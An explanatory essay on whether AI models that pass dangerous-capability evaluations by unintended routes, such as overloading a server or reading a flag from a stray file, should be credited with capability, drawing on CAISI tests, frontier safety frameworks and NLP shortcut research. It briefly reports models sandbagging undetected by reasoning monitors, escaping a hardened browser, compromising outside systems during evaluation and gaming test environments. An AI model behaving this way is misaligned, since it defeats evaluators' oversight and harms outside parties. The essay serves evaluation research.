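# Whether shortcut solutions count as genuine capability in hazard evaluations

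## What hazard evaluations are and what their scores decide

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found AI models crashing target servers by overloading them instead of using the particular flaw they had been told to attack. Testers must then decide whether such a model passed. An examiner who wanted to know whether the model could use that flaw would have to fail it, even though it took the server down.

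Hazard evaluations, also called dangerous-capability evaluations, test whether an AI model could do something dangerous, such as break into a computer system or help somebody make a biological weapon. They concern what a model could do, not what it usually does or what harm it has caused so far. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an adversary along a misuse path, the sequence of steps that leads from access to the model to a harmful result. Whether harm follows also depends on other things, such as the user's intentions and any filter on the model's output.

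The companies that build models run hazard evaluations on them, usually before release. Government institutes, including CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom, also run these evaluations, as do university groups and independent organisations such as METR, which tests models on long autonomous tasks.

### From a score to a decision

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, describes how risk thresholds work. A developer or regulator sets a threshold, often in terms of evaluation results. A model that crosses it, such as one that could substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks, triggers a specific action.

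Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a set of "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path if nobody added safeguards. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the level when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to make additional harm at a severe scale likely. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a level, and sets an alert threshold meant to trigger if the model might reach the level before the next full assessment. Test scores inform that threshold, alongside expert judgement and other information.

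If a model has reached a level for misuse, Google releases it outside the company only once it has a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards suffice) and a governance body has accepted the remaining risk. The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, also need adequate protection against theft. If the model has not reached any level, Google deems it acceptable for further development and deployment because it should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. Google therefore treats a low result as a positive reason to go ahead.

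OpenAI once reasoned the same way about all its models. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it wrote that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their own limitations. It had found in evaluations that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only a high-level goal.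 This uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Its two reasons for slowing down were the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which agents under evaluation had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of Astra to all use of the model with tools, and estimated that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

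By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The evidence came from automated benchmarks and from expert assessments in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, and at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

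### Questions and tasks

The simpler of the two main formats is the multiple-choice question about hazardous knowledge. The best-known set is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question has four options, so a model guessing at random should answer about a quarter of the questions correctly. Jin and colleagues use the format to measure what a model discloses when asked directly. They convert the answers into a score with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty.

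Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark and have clear correct answers. But picking the right answer from four is easier than producing it, so Jin and colleagues treat their score as an upper bound on what a model would recall unaided. Picking the right answer is also very different from carrying out a task. In their tests of twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics, models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted a user who kept pressing them for dangerous material.

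The other format is the agent task. The model gets tools, such as a command line or the ability to write and run programs. It acts, sees what happened, and acts again. In a cybersecurity task, the testers give it a simulated target to attack that is cut off from systems that matter.

Many of these tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which began as competitions for human hackers. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in the target system. Submitting the right string is supposed to show that a competitor has broken in, because there should be no other way to get it. Cybench, one of the benchmarks that CAISI runs, consists of 40 such challenges from past competitions.

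Other tasks have no flag and instead check the state of the target. *CVE-Bench* (2025) is named after the CVE numbers that identify entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. In one version of the test, the model receives a description of such a flaw, for instance one in a WordPress plugin that exposes a site to data loss, and attacks a web application that contains it. The attack succeeds if it achieves one of eight effects, including reading a file, altering the database and making the application unavailable (denial of service).

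Either way, a grader decides whether the attempt passed. In most agent tasks the grader is a program, since people could not mark thousands of attempts by hand. It compares the submitted string with the flag, or checks whether the server still responds, but it has no access to what the testers intended. NIST therefore considers an evaluation sound only if its tasks and scoring capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming by the model. This is harder with agents than with quiz questions, because a model that can run code can reach the same result in many ways.

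The grader can also be a language model, typically when the output is free text. Jin and colleagues compared their model grader with three human experts. The grader ranked the models in roughly the same order as the experts did but scored them about 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models.

A grader usually records only a pass or a fail. To find out how the model got that result, testers use the transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this as the log of an agent's activity on a task, from the initial instruction onward, including the model's own commentary. Transcripts can be long, and there are many of them. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that CAISI built a tool around a language model to search its old transcripts for suspicious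 passes, and that human reviewers then confirmed each one CAISI reported. Without this step, the server crash would have been recorded as an ordinary success.

### Two kinds of error, and why scores may run low

A hazard evaluation can produce a miss, where testers judge a model safe although it has the dangerous capability, or a false alarm, where they judge a model dangerous although it lacks the capability. The two errors need not be equally harmful, and much of the unease about hazard evaluations comes from a suspicion that they are more prone to misses than to false alarms.

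Refusals are one reason a low score may not show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Commercial models decline many requests about weapons or intrusion, so a test that scores refusals as failures may understate what the models can do. Jin and colleagues also found services that silently dropped models' replies, at rates of up to 78.6%. Refusals protect the public while they last, but Google points out that anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove the safeguards its developer trained into it.

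Testers may also get low scores from a model because they give it too little time, inadequate tools, or poor scaffolding (the software that passes it information and carries out its commands). *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate alone does not show "whether a model can be engineered to solve more tasks". Google tries to allow for this by testing with suitable scaffolding and extra computing power, but it concedes that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk.

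A model may also simply give up. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) measured how much this matters on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into a working attack. The grader awards partial credit for 16 capabilities, from reaching the flawed code up to running code of the attacker's choice, which earns full marks. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, had a budget of 2,000 turns per attempt, where a turn is one model response.

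Under the benchmark's original rules, an attempt ends as soon as the model stops using its tools, for example because it declares that no further progress is possible. More than 90% of attempts ended this way before the budget ran out. Kang and colleagues then reran the models with a standing instruction to continue and with summaries to keep the growing record manageable. DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 capabilities to 4.90, and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39.

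Scores rose again when the researchers restarted a model from a summary whenever it began to stop repeatedly, and had it record "this is impossible" as an unproven conclusion. On 21 tasks that a stronger model had already solved completely, MiMo had covered 32.4% of the capabilities under the original rule, counting whatever it managed in any of three attempts. After this change, it covered 67.0%. The weights were the same throughout, so a tester who ended each attempt when the model stopped would have credited it with less than half of what it proved able to do.

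Most of the gains from continuing came early, and DeepSeek gained almost nothing after 500 turns. Its improvement on the 20 harder tasks was about half as large as on the other 21. When a model stops early on a problem well beyond its ability, its score may not understate its capability by much.

The last reason is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could sandbag without being detected by the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade these monitors, so the finding shows what Astra could do under instruction. It is not evidence that Astra held back in the tests that decided its release.

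Some hazard evaluations produce scores that are too high rather than too low. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had already been exposed to material from the benchmark, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra also did well on that test. Jin and colleagues argue that a knowledge score alone overstates risk, since a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. Each test has to be checked individually to find out whether it errs low or high.

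Still, a score may already be too low, and discounting an unexpected success that testers find in a transcript could then make it less accurate. Discounting the success would correct the score if it had nothing to do with any real danger. To tell these cases apart, testers need to know what they learn about the danger a model poses when it passes a hazard evaluation by a route the evaluation's designers did not intend.

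## Why shortcuts were discounted in language-understanding benchmarks

Researchers who study language understanding had to deal with models passing tests in unintended ways some years before hazard evaluators did, and most decided that such success should not count. Between about 2018 and 2022, they developed ways to detect it and introduced much of the vocabulary now used to describe it. A shortcut is a way of passing a test without using the ability it was meant to measure. An artifact is an accidental feature of a test that makes a shortcut possible.

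### GLUE and natural language inference

Much of this work concerned the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing collections of English test questions. Its nine tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive, and a public leaderboard ranked models by their average score. Wang and colleagues wanted to encourage models whose understanding went "beyond the detection of superficial correspondences" between inputs and outputs.

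*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the best average score on GLUE rose quickly, from 70.0 at the benchmark's launch to 83.9 in May 2019, while people with brief training scored 87.1. Models soon passed the human score, so *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder successor. The AI Index (2021) reported that Microsoft's model DeBERTa had passed the human average on SuperGLUE as well, by 90.3 to 89.8. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) observes that the field had come to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress. It therefore mattered a good deal whether a high score reflected understanding.

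Four of GLUE's nine tasks are forms of natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One pair in SNLI, a collection of 570,000 such pairs drawn from photo captions, has the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The right label is contradiction, since people who sell things take money for them.

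A model could reach that label by connecting selling with payment or by noticing the word "not". For each caption in SNLI, crowd workers wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. A quick way to write a false hypothesis is to deny something in the caption, so words like "no", "nobody" and "nothing" appear far more often in contradictions than elsewhere.

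Workers had habits for the other labels too. When they had to write something that might be true, they often added a purpose, such as the woman selling her sticks "to help provide for her family". When they had to write something certainly true, they made the caption vaguer, calling a dog an animal or a beach "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their worked example changed two dogs in a field to "animals outdoors". The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

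### A classifier that never saw the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how much these habits revealed about the correct label. They trained and tested a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. On SNLI it chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, the largest inference task in GLUE, whose premises come from ten sources including fiction and government reports, it scored 53.9% on familiar kinds of text and 52.3% on unfamiliar ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

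The classifier achieved these scores by combining many weak cues rather than relying on any single word. None of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions.

In a partial-input test, the tester removes the same part of every question, trains a new model on what is left and counts how many answers it gets right. A high score shows that a model can answer many of the questions without the missing part. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the test to ten inference datasets, and on six of them the model given only the hypotheses did clearly better than giving the same answer every time.

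A low score on a partial-input test proves much less than a high one. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrated this by giving a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. The model's accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the questions it had previously got wrong. For one of these questions, the extra word was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a young boy was crying. The model now correctly answered "contradiction", having trained on captions in which children smile at cameras. Neither the noun nor the hypothesis reveals the label on its own, so an ordinary partial-input test misses the pattern.

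A classifier's high score on hypotheses alone also doesn't show how a model answers when it has the whole question. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy questions, which their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three leading inference models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports that conclusion, but the model must also have got some information from the premises, because 72.7% is more than twice what guessing would achieve, even though these were questions where the hypothesis had misled the classifier.

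### Questions on which the shortcut must fail

A more direct approach is to write questions that any model using a particular shortcut will answer wrongly. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this for word overlap, the assumption that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its own words. The assumption gives the right answer for some pairs, such as "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". Among such pairs in MNLI's training data, it held for 2,158 and failed for only 261, so training on them did little to discourage the shortcut.

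McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, covers this assumption and two narrower versions of it, with 10,000 sentence pairs generated from templates for each. The assumption gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. The strongest model they tested was BERT, released by Google in 2018, which scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test.

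| What the model may assume | Pair on which the assumption fails | BERT where the assumption is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A premise implies anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| A premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
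| A premise implies any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

A model that couldn't parse the grammar and guessed would have scored near 50% in both columns. BERT scored far lower in the last column because it answered "entailment" almost every time. People did not share this bias. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI and averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair, and three linguists averaged 97%.

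McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs in the style of HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and BERT scored 100% on every part of the test. It had been capable of the distinction all along, but MNLI had contained too few examples that required it. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the extra training data, BERT handled some of those types well and failed completely on others.

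### BERT and the word "not"

In the HANS experiment, BERT still scored well on ordinary questions but failed on unusual ones. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found a task on which BERT's success disappeared entirely.

Each question in this task gives a claim and a reason for it, and the model must pick which of two unstated assumptions links them. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model must choose between the assumption that other search engines do not redirect to Google, which makes the argument work, and the assumption that they all do, which makes it fail. Answering seems to require some knowledge of search engines and monopolies. In an earlier competition, all but one of the entries had scored 60% or less. The best of BERT's 20 runs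 reached 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task, though the median was 71%.

Niven and Kao doubted that BERT understood the arguments. They trained it on the two candidate assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, which left no argument to understand. Its best run still scored 71%. The word "not" partly explained this score. In 64% of the questions, exactly one candidate contained it, and that candidate was correct 61% of the time.

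The researchers then balanced the test so that the word "not" no longer hinted at the right answer. They added a copy of every question with the claim negated and the right answer switched. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the correct assumption becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. The candidate answers are the same in both versions, so a model that always prefers "not" gets one right and the other wrong. On the balanced test, BERT's best run scored 53% and its average was 50%, which is chance.

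Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The balanced test is much better evidence for this than the 71% score, which shows only that BERT could have ignored the argument. In the balanced test, the candidates carried no information by themselves, so BERT had to use the claim and the reason to beat chance, and it failed to do so.

### Two definitions

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases like these from across machine learning. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. Standard benchmarks cannot expose such rules because their makers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test sets. Any accident in how they gathered the data then appears in both sets,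 so a rule that exploits it passes the test. Exposing the rule requires test data that differ systematically from the training data.

One example of a shortcut comes from a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there.

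Geirhos and colleagues also propose a rule, adapted from a maxim in animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning would adequately explain its success. Following the rule will sometimes lead researchers to underrate a model, but Geirhos and colleagues accepted that risk because they saw others overrating models.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, wanted to know which correlations deserve the label "spurious". Their answer was that, in a test of language understanding, all simple ones do. Let *y* be the label of a question and *x*ᵢ a simple feature of it, such as whether it contains the word "amazing". With two possible labels, a task is a competency problem if

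p(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature *x*ᵢ.

If every label is equally likely given any single feature, no single feature helps predict the answer, and a model can succeed only by working out how the features combine. With three labels, as in SNLI, each label's probability would be one third. A feature is an artifact if the observed proportion of a label among examples with that feature differs from this probability by a statistically significant amount.

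They also modelled how artifacts get into a dataset. Suppose half of all possible reviews containing "amazing" are positive and half are negative, but the person collecting them finds the negative ones odd and discards each with probability *r*. For every positive review kept, 1 − *r* negative ones remain, so the share of reviews containing "amazing" that are positive becomes 1/(2 − *r*). If the collector discards half of the negative ones, two thirds of the remaining reviews are positive. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce this bias.

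In fact larger datasets have more detectable artifacts. For a word that occurs *n* times, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share *p̂* with the expected share *p*₀ by computing

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

Suppose that 40% of the SNLI pairs containing some word have the same label, instead of the expected third. If the word occurs 100 times, *z* is about 1.4, which could easily be chance. If it occurs 10,000 times, *z* is about 14, far above the threshold of roughly 5 for testing all 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary. By this standard, even "for", "to" and "near" are artifacts in SNLI, and such words affect models' predictions. When Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI, its confidence in entailment was on average 14.7 percentage points higher for words strongly associated with that label than for words with no such association.

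### Two reasons for discounting a shortcut

These researchers had two reasons for refusing to credit a shortcut. One is that it fails on new data. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is associated with contradiction in text that crowd workers wrote for a benchmark, but not in text that people write under more natural conditions. A model that relies on this association will make mistakes outside the benchmark. This objection matters even to someone who cares only about whether a model's answers are correct.

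The other reason is that shortcuts bypass the construct, the quality that a test is supposed to measure. GLUE was designed to measure understanding, and correct labels were only evidence of it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that nobody would be interested in a machine's ability to reproduce human labels as such, since a lookup table could do the same. On this view, a shortcut deserves no credit even if it never fails.

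Both reasons applied to HANS and the balanced argument test, but one can apply without the other, as in a case Gardner and colleagues describe. Real film reviews that contain "amazing" are more often positive, so somebody building a program to sort reviews should use that correlation, which will also help with new reviews. But a test of whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment should remove it, because a competent reader knows that the word can also be sarcastic or negated. Whether using the correlation is a fault therefore depends only on the purpose of the test.

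*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses. It scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on a new inference dataset written by GPT-4. The shortcut worked even though GPT-4 had written the new hypotheses, apparently because they contained similar telltale words. Success on the new data does not make the classifier good at inference, since it never saw a premise.

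Geirhos and colleagues include failure to transfer in their definition of a shortcut, so a rule that works everywhere is not one. Gardner and colleagues would still call the feature behind such a rule an artifact. If "shortcut" means any way around the intended ability, the term covers rules that work everywhere as well as those that later fail.

Hazard evaluators need to consider the two reasons separately. When models crashed CAISI's target servers by overloading them, they bypassed the flaw that the testers had specified. If the same overload would crash servers outside the test, the objection that shortcuts fail on new data doesn't apply. Whether the shortcut fails to measure the intended ability still depends on what the testers set out to measure.

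### Dissent at the time

By 2022 some researchers thought the discounting had gone too far. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, objected that the word "spurious" covered two very different kinds of feature. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant to whether the review is positive, and a good model should ignore it. But even a perfect reader has to rely on the word "not" in some cases. Given the premise that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is labeled a contradiction, and removing "not" would change the label.

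They express the difference with two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it with something else would change the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would change that label to the one the feature is associated with. A director's name is low on both, whereas "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Relying on a necessary feature is a fault only when a model neglects the other words that determine the feature's effect.

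Joshi and colleagues made this point against Gardner and colleagues, whom they read as condemning any reliance on a single feature. The two positions are closer than that reading suggests, because Gardner and colleagues also held that meaning lies in how words combine, and they objected to datasets in which one word predicts the label by itself. The distinction still matters for remedies, because a test-maker who removes every predictive word will also remove some that carry meaning. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) also raises this danger.

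Joshi and colleagues also questioned how much the HANS results showed. They collected MNLI questions in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise but the premise does not imply the hypothesis. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, got 93.6% of these right but only 56.2% of the corresponding part of HANS. A smaller BERT model scored 82.5% and 12.9% respectively. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "probably", so low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar. But unfamiliarity alone does not explain BERT's 12.9%, which is far below chance. BERT seems to have relied on word overlap when the grammar was unfamiliar, but overlap accounted for less of its success on ordinary questions than the HANS results had suggested.

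Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, reached a similar view of the partial-input test. They took questions that a simpler model had answered without properly using the premise, and rewrote the premise so that the same hypothesis had a different correct label. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks the ox in a green field. In the new one, she rides it in the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

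A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data, artifacts included, got between 76% and 90% of the edited SNLI questions right for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it got only 42% right. In most cases, the model followed the premise even though the hypothesis contained cues for the old answer. Srikanth and Rudinger recommend treating a high partial-input score as a warning that a model might be ignoring context, not as proof that it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) still makes the same distinction between a cue existing and models using it.

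The broadest criticism came from Samuel Bowman, who had helped to write both *GLUE* and the paper by Gururangan and colleagues. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers had grown so wary of hype that they regularly described models as less capable than they were. One cause was outdated evidence. In a 2017 study, inserting misleading sentences into reading-comprehension passages lowered the best model's score from 81 to 39 on one version of the test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same version, but papers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

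Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models, and none examined a model released after the summer of 2019. Yet on one commonsense test in SuperGLUE, BERT had scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa had scored 96%. The failures on HANS similarly became outdated. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists a DeBERTa model trained on MNLI at 98.5% on the word-overlap part. Size alone did not guarantee a high score, since *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as the much smaller RoBERTa.

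Some tests also make a low score almost inevitable. If test makers keep only the questions a certain model gets wrong, that model will score zero however able it is, and similar models will do badly too. Bowman therefore proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state which model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes, because developers tend to reproduce them in the next generation of models, while failures often disappear.

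Bowman thought that underclaiming did practical harm. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist that the system understands nothing, and it may then ignore them when they warn, correctly, that the system is biased. Underclaiming also leaves people unprepared for more powerful models, including ones that might be catastrophically dangerous. In hazard evaluation terms, he was worried that a field organised to prevent false alarms would miss real capabilities. None of this implies that BERT understood arguments, and Bowman did not suggest that it did. He asked researchers to demand as much evidence for a claim that a model cannot do something as for a claim that it can.

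## Capability as a skill and capability as a harmful outcome

Hazard evaluators often disagree about what it means for a model to be able to do something, although Bowman's request assumes agreement. The skill reading defines a capability as the ability to succeed by a specified kind of method, such as exploiting a particular flaw in a web server. The outcome reading defines it as the ability to cause a specified effect, such as taking the server offline, by any method available outside the test.

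Each reading corresponds to a probability. Let *E* be the effect and *r* the specified route:

skill = P(*E* by route *r* | the model tries *r*)

outcome = P(*E* by any route | the model pursues *E* as well as it can)

The outcome probability covers targets as they exist outside the test, attacked with the time, tools and access a real attacker would have. For the skill probability, testers may choose any targets. "As well as it can" means with the instructions and scaffolding that work best.

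If the targets and resources are the same, the skill probability cannot exceed the outcome probability. Someone who wants *E* can tell the model to use *r*, and it will then succeed by *r* as often as the skill probability predicts. Any successes by other routes add to that. A model left to choose its own route might do worse, for instance by wasting time on a hopeless one, which is why the outcome formula assumes good instructions.

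Skill can be much higher than outcome probability when real targets differ from test targets. Suppose every test server has a certain flaw, and a model can exploit it on 80% of them. If only 10% of real servers have the flaw and the model has no other way to attack them, its outcome probability is 8%.

### Open windows and copied keys

A burglar on a street of 100 houses can pick the lock at 30 of them, and 15 of the others have an open window. His skill at picking locks is 30%, but his chance of getting into a house is 45%.

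An instructor tests the burglar on 20 practice houses where the builders left every window open. He climbs into all 20, but this 100% success rate estimates neither his skill nor how often he would get into real houses. The instructor would have to shut the windows and fit locks like those on the street to measure his skill, or leave windows open about as often as residents do to measure the outcome. Practice houses can also understate the danger he poses if they lack the back doors and hidden spare keys he would find on a real street.

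A second thief has a copied key that fits only the practice houses. He also scores 100%, but he can't get into any house on the street, so his score is not evidence of capability, either as a skill or as a harmful outcome. NIST reports a similar case at CAISI, where agents found the solution to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file that was in the test environment by accident.

Both men took a shortcut instead of picking a lock, so they are equivalent on the skill reading. They differ on the outcome reading, because the first man is a threat to anyone who leaves a window open, while the second is not a threat to anyone.

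### Irrelevant easiness

Educational testers had terms for this problem before language models existed. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, and names two main threats to it. Construct under-representation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also depend on something the test is not meant to measure.

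Such variance can lower or raise scores. A history test written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower scores than their knowledge of history deserves, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores, either because stray clues let some people answer correctly without the ability in question or because the material is already familiar to them. One of his examples is a sight-reading exercise that uses a piece the musician has already practised.

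These concepts give different verdicts on the same event, depending on the construct:

| Event in the test | Construct: exploiting the specified flaw | Construct: taking real servers offline |
|---|---|---|
| The model overloads the server in a way that would also work on real servers | Irrelevant easiness | Part of the construct |
| The model stops the server through a fault that only the test version has | Irrelevant easiness | Irrelevant easiness |
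| Testers block every route except the flaw | No threat to validity | Under-representation |
| Broken tools prevent the model from sending its attack | Irrelevant difficulty | Irrelevant difficulty |

Messick accepted that relevance depends on purpose. He wrote that if a tester only wants to predict performance in a job that requires reading, then reading ability is a relevant source of variance even in a test of subject knowledge. The same reasoning applies to easiness. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could shut down a hospital's servers is also predicting performance, and has no reason to ignore an attack because it is crude. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious", especially for tests in which people carry out complex tasks, as agents do in hazard evaluations.

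Messick had made a similar distinction in earlier work. *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity* (Messick, 1994) distinguishes assessing a performance in its own right from using it to assess knowledge or skill. *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (Messick, 1992) examines two claimed advantages of realistic tests, authenticity and directness. An authentic test is supposed to leave out nothing important, and a direct test is supposed to let in nothing irrelevant. Hazard evaluators who close every unintended route make their test direct, but if capability means achieving the harmful outcome, the test may no longer be authentic.

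Computer scientists call a test sound if every output it passes meets the intended goal, and complete if it passes every output that meets it (*From Grind to Grasp*, 2026). Unsound graders produce false alarms, and incomplete ones produce misses. A grader that checks only whether the server has stopped responding is sound if the goal is to stop the server, but unsound if the goal is to exploit a flaw. Completeness matters more when capability means causing a harmful outcome. CVE-Bench recognises eight harmful effects, so a model that did some other kind of damage would fail.

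### What it takes to be able to do something

The most prominent philosophical theory of ability is the conditional analysis, under which a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried (*Abilities*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapted this idea to machine learning, defining a model as having a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition.

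Harding and Sharadin require this to hold under some set of background conditions, such as the prompt and the software around the model. Failure on one bad prompt therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a capability. They also use "trying" in a sense that requires no intentions. A model tries to do X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

One proposed test of whether a model is really performing a task is to vary the input. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. If a model is really adding when it answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", it should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24 and the same answer when the question is reworded. A model told to output 57 whatever the question gets the original sum right but fails the test, because it still answers 57 when 23 becomes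 24.

The test is meant to exclude coincidences. In their main example, a man called Kevin reliably separates Ming vases from forgeries, but only because the forgeries he sees happen to be in worse condition. They compare this with BERT's reliance on word overlap. On their account, however, a shortcut can amount to a capability, since they say that if Kevin's rule of thumb gave the right answer for every vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries by using it.

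Whether the server crash passes depends on what X is. Suppose X is "exploit this flaw". If the testers repair only that flaw, a model that is trying to exploit it should change its behaviour. A model that floods the server with data will behave as before, so it was not trying to do X. Harding and Sharadin would have testers discard that attempt and judge the model on the rest.

Now suppose X is "take this server offline". The repair no longer matters, so the model should ignore it. A limit on incoming traffic would matter, and a model directed at X should respond by looking for another method. A model that floods the server with data can pass this version of the test, and if flooding works reliably across servers, the model has the capability.

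Copying the key doesn't count as capability on either reading. If X is "break into this system", a model that copies the flag from a stray file will submit the same string even after testers rebuild the system's defences. The account therefore rules out success unrelated to the target, but it can't settle which X a hazard evaluation should test, because that depends on what people fear.

The requirement of reliability is open to objection. It makes sense for a vase expert, whose employer needs most of his verdicts to be right, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a chance of

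1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

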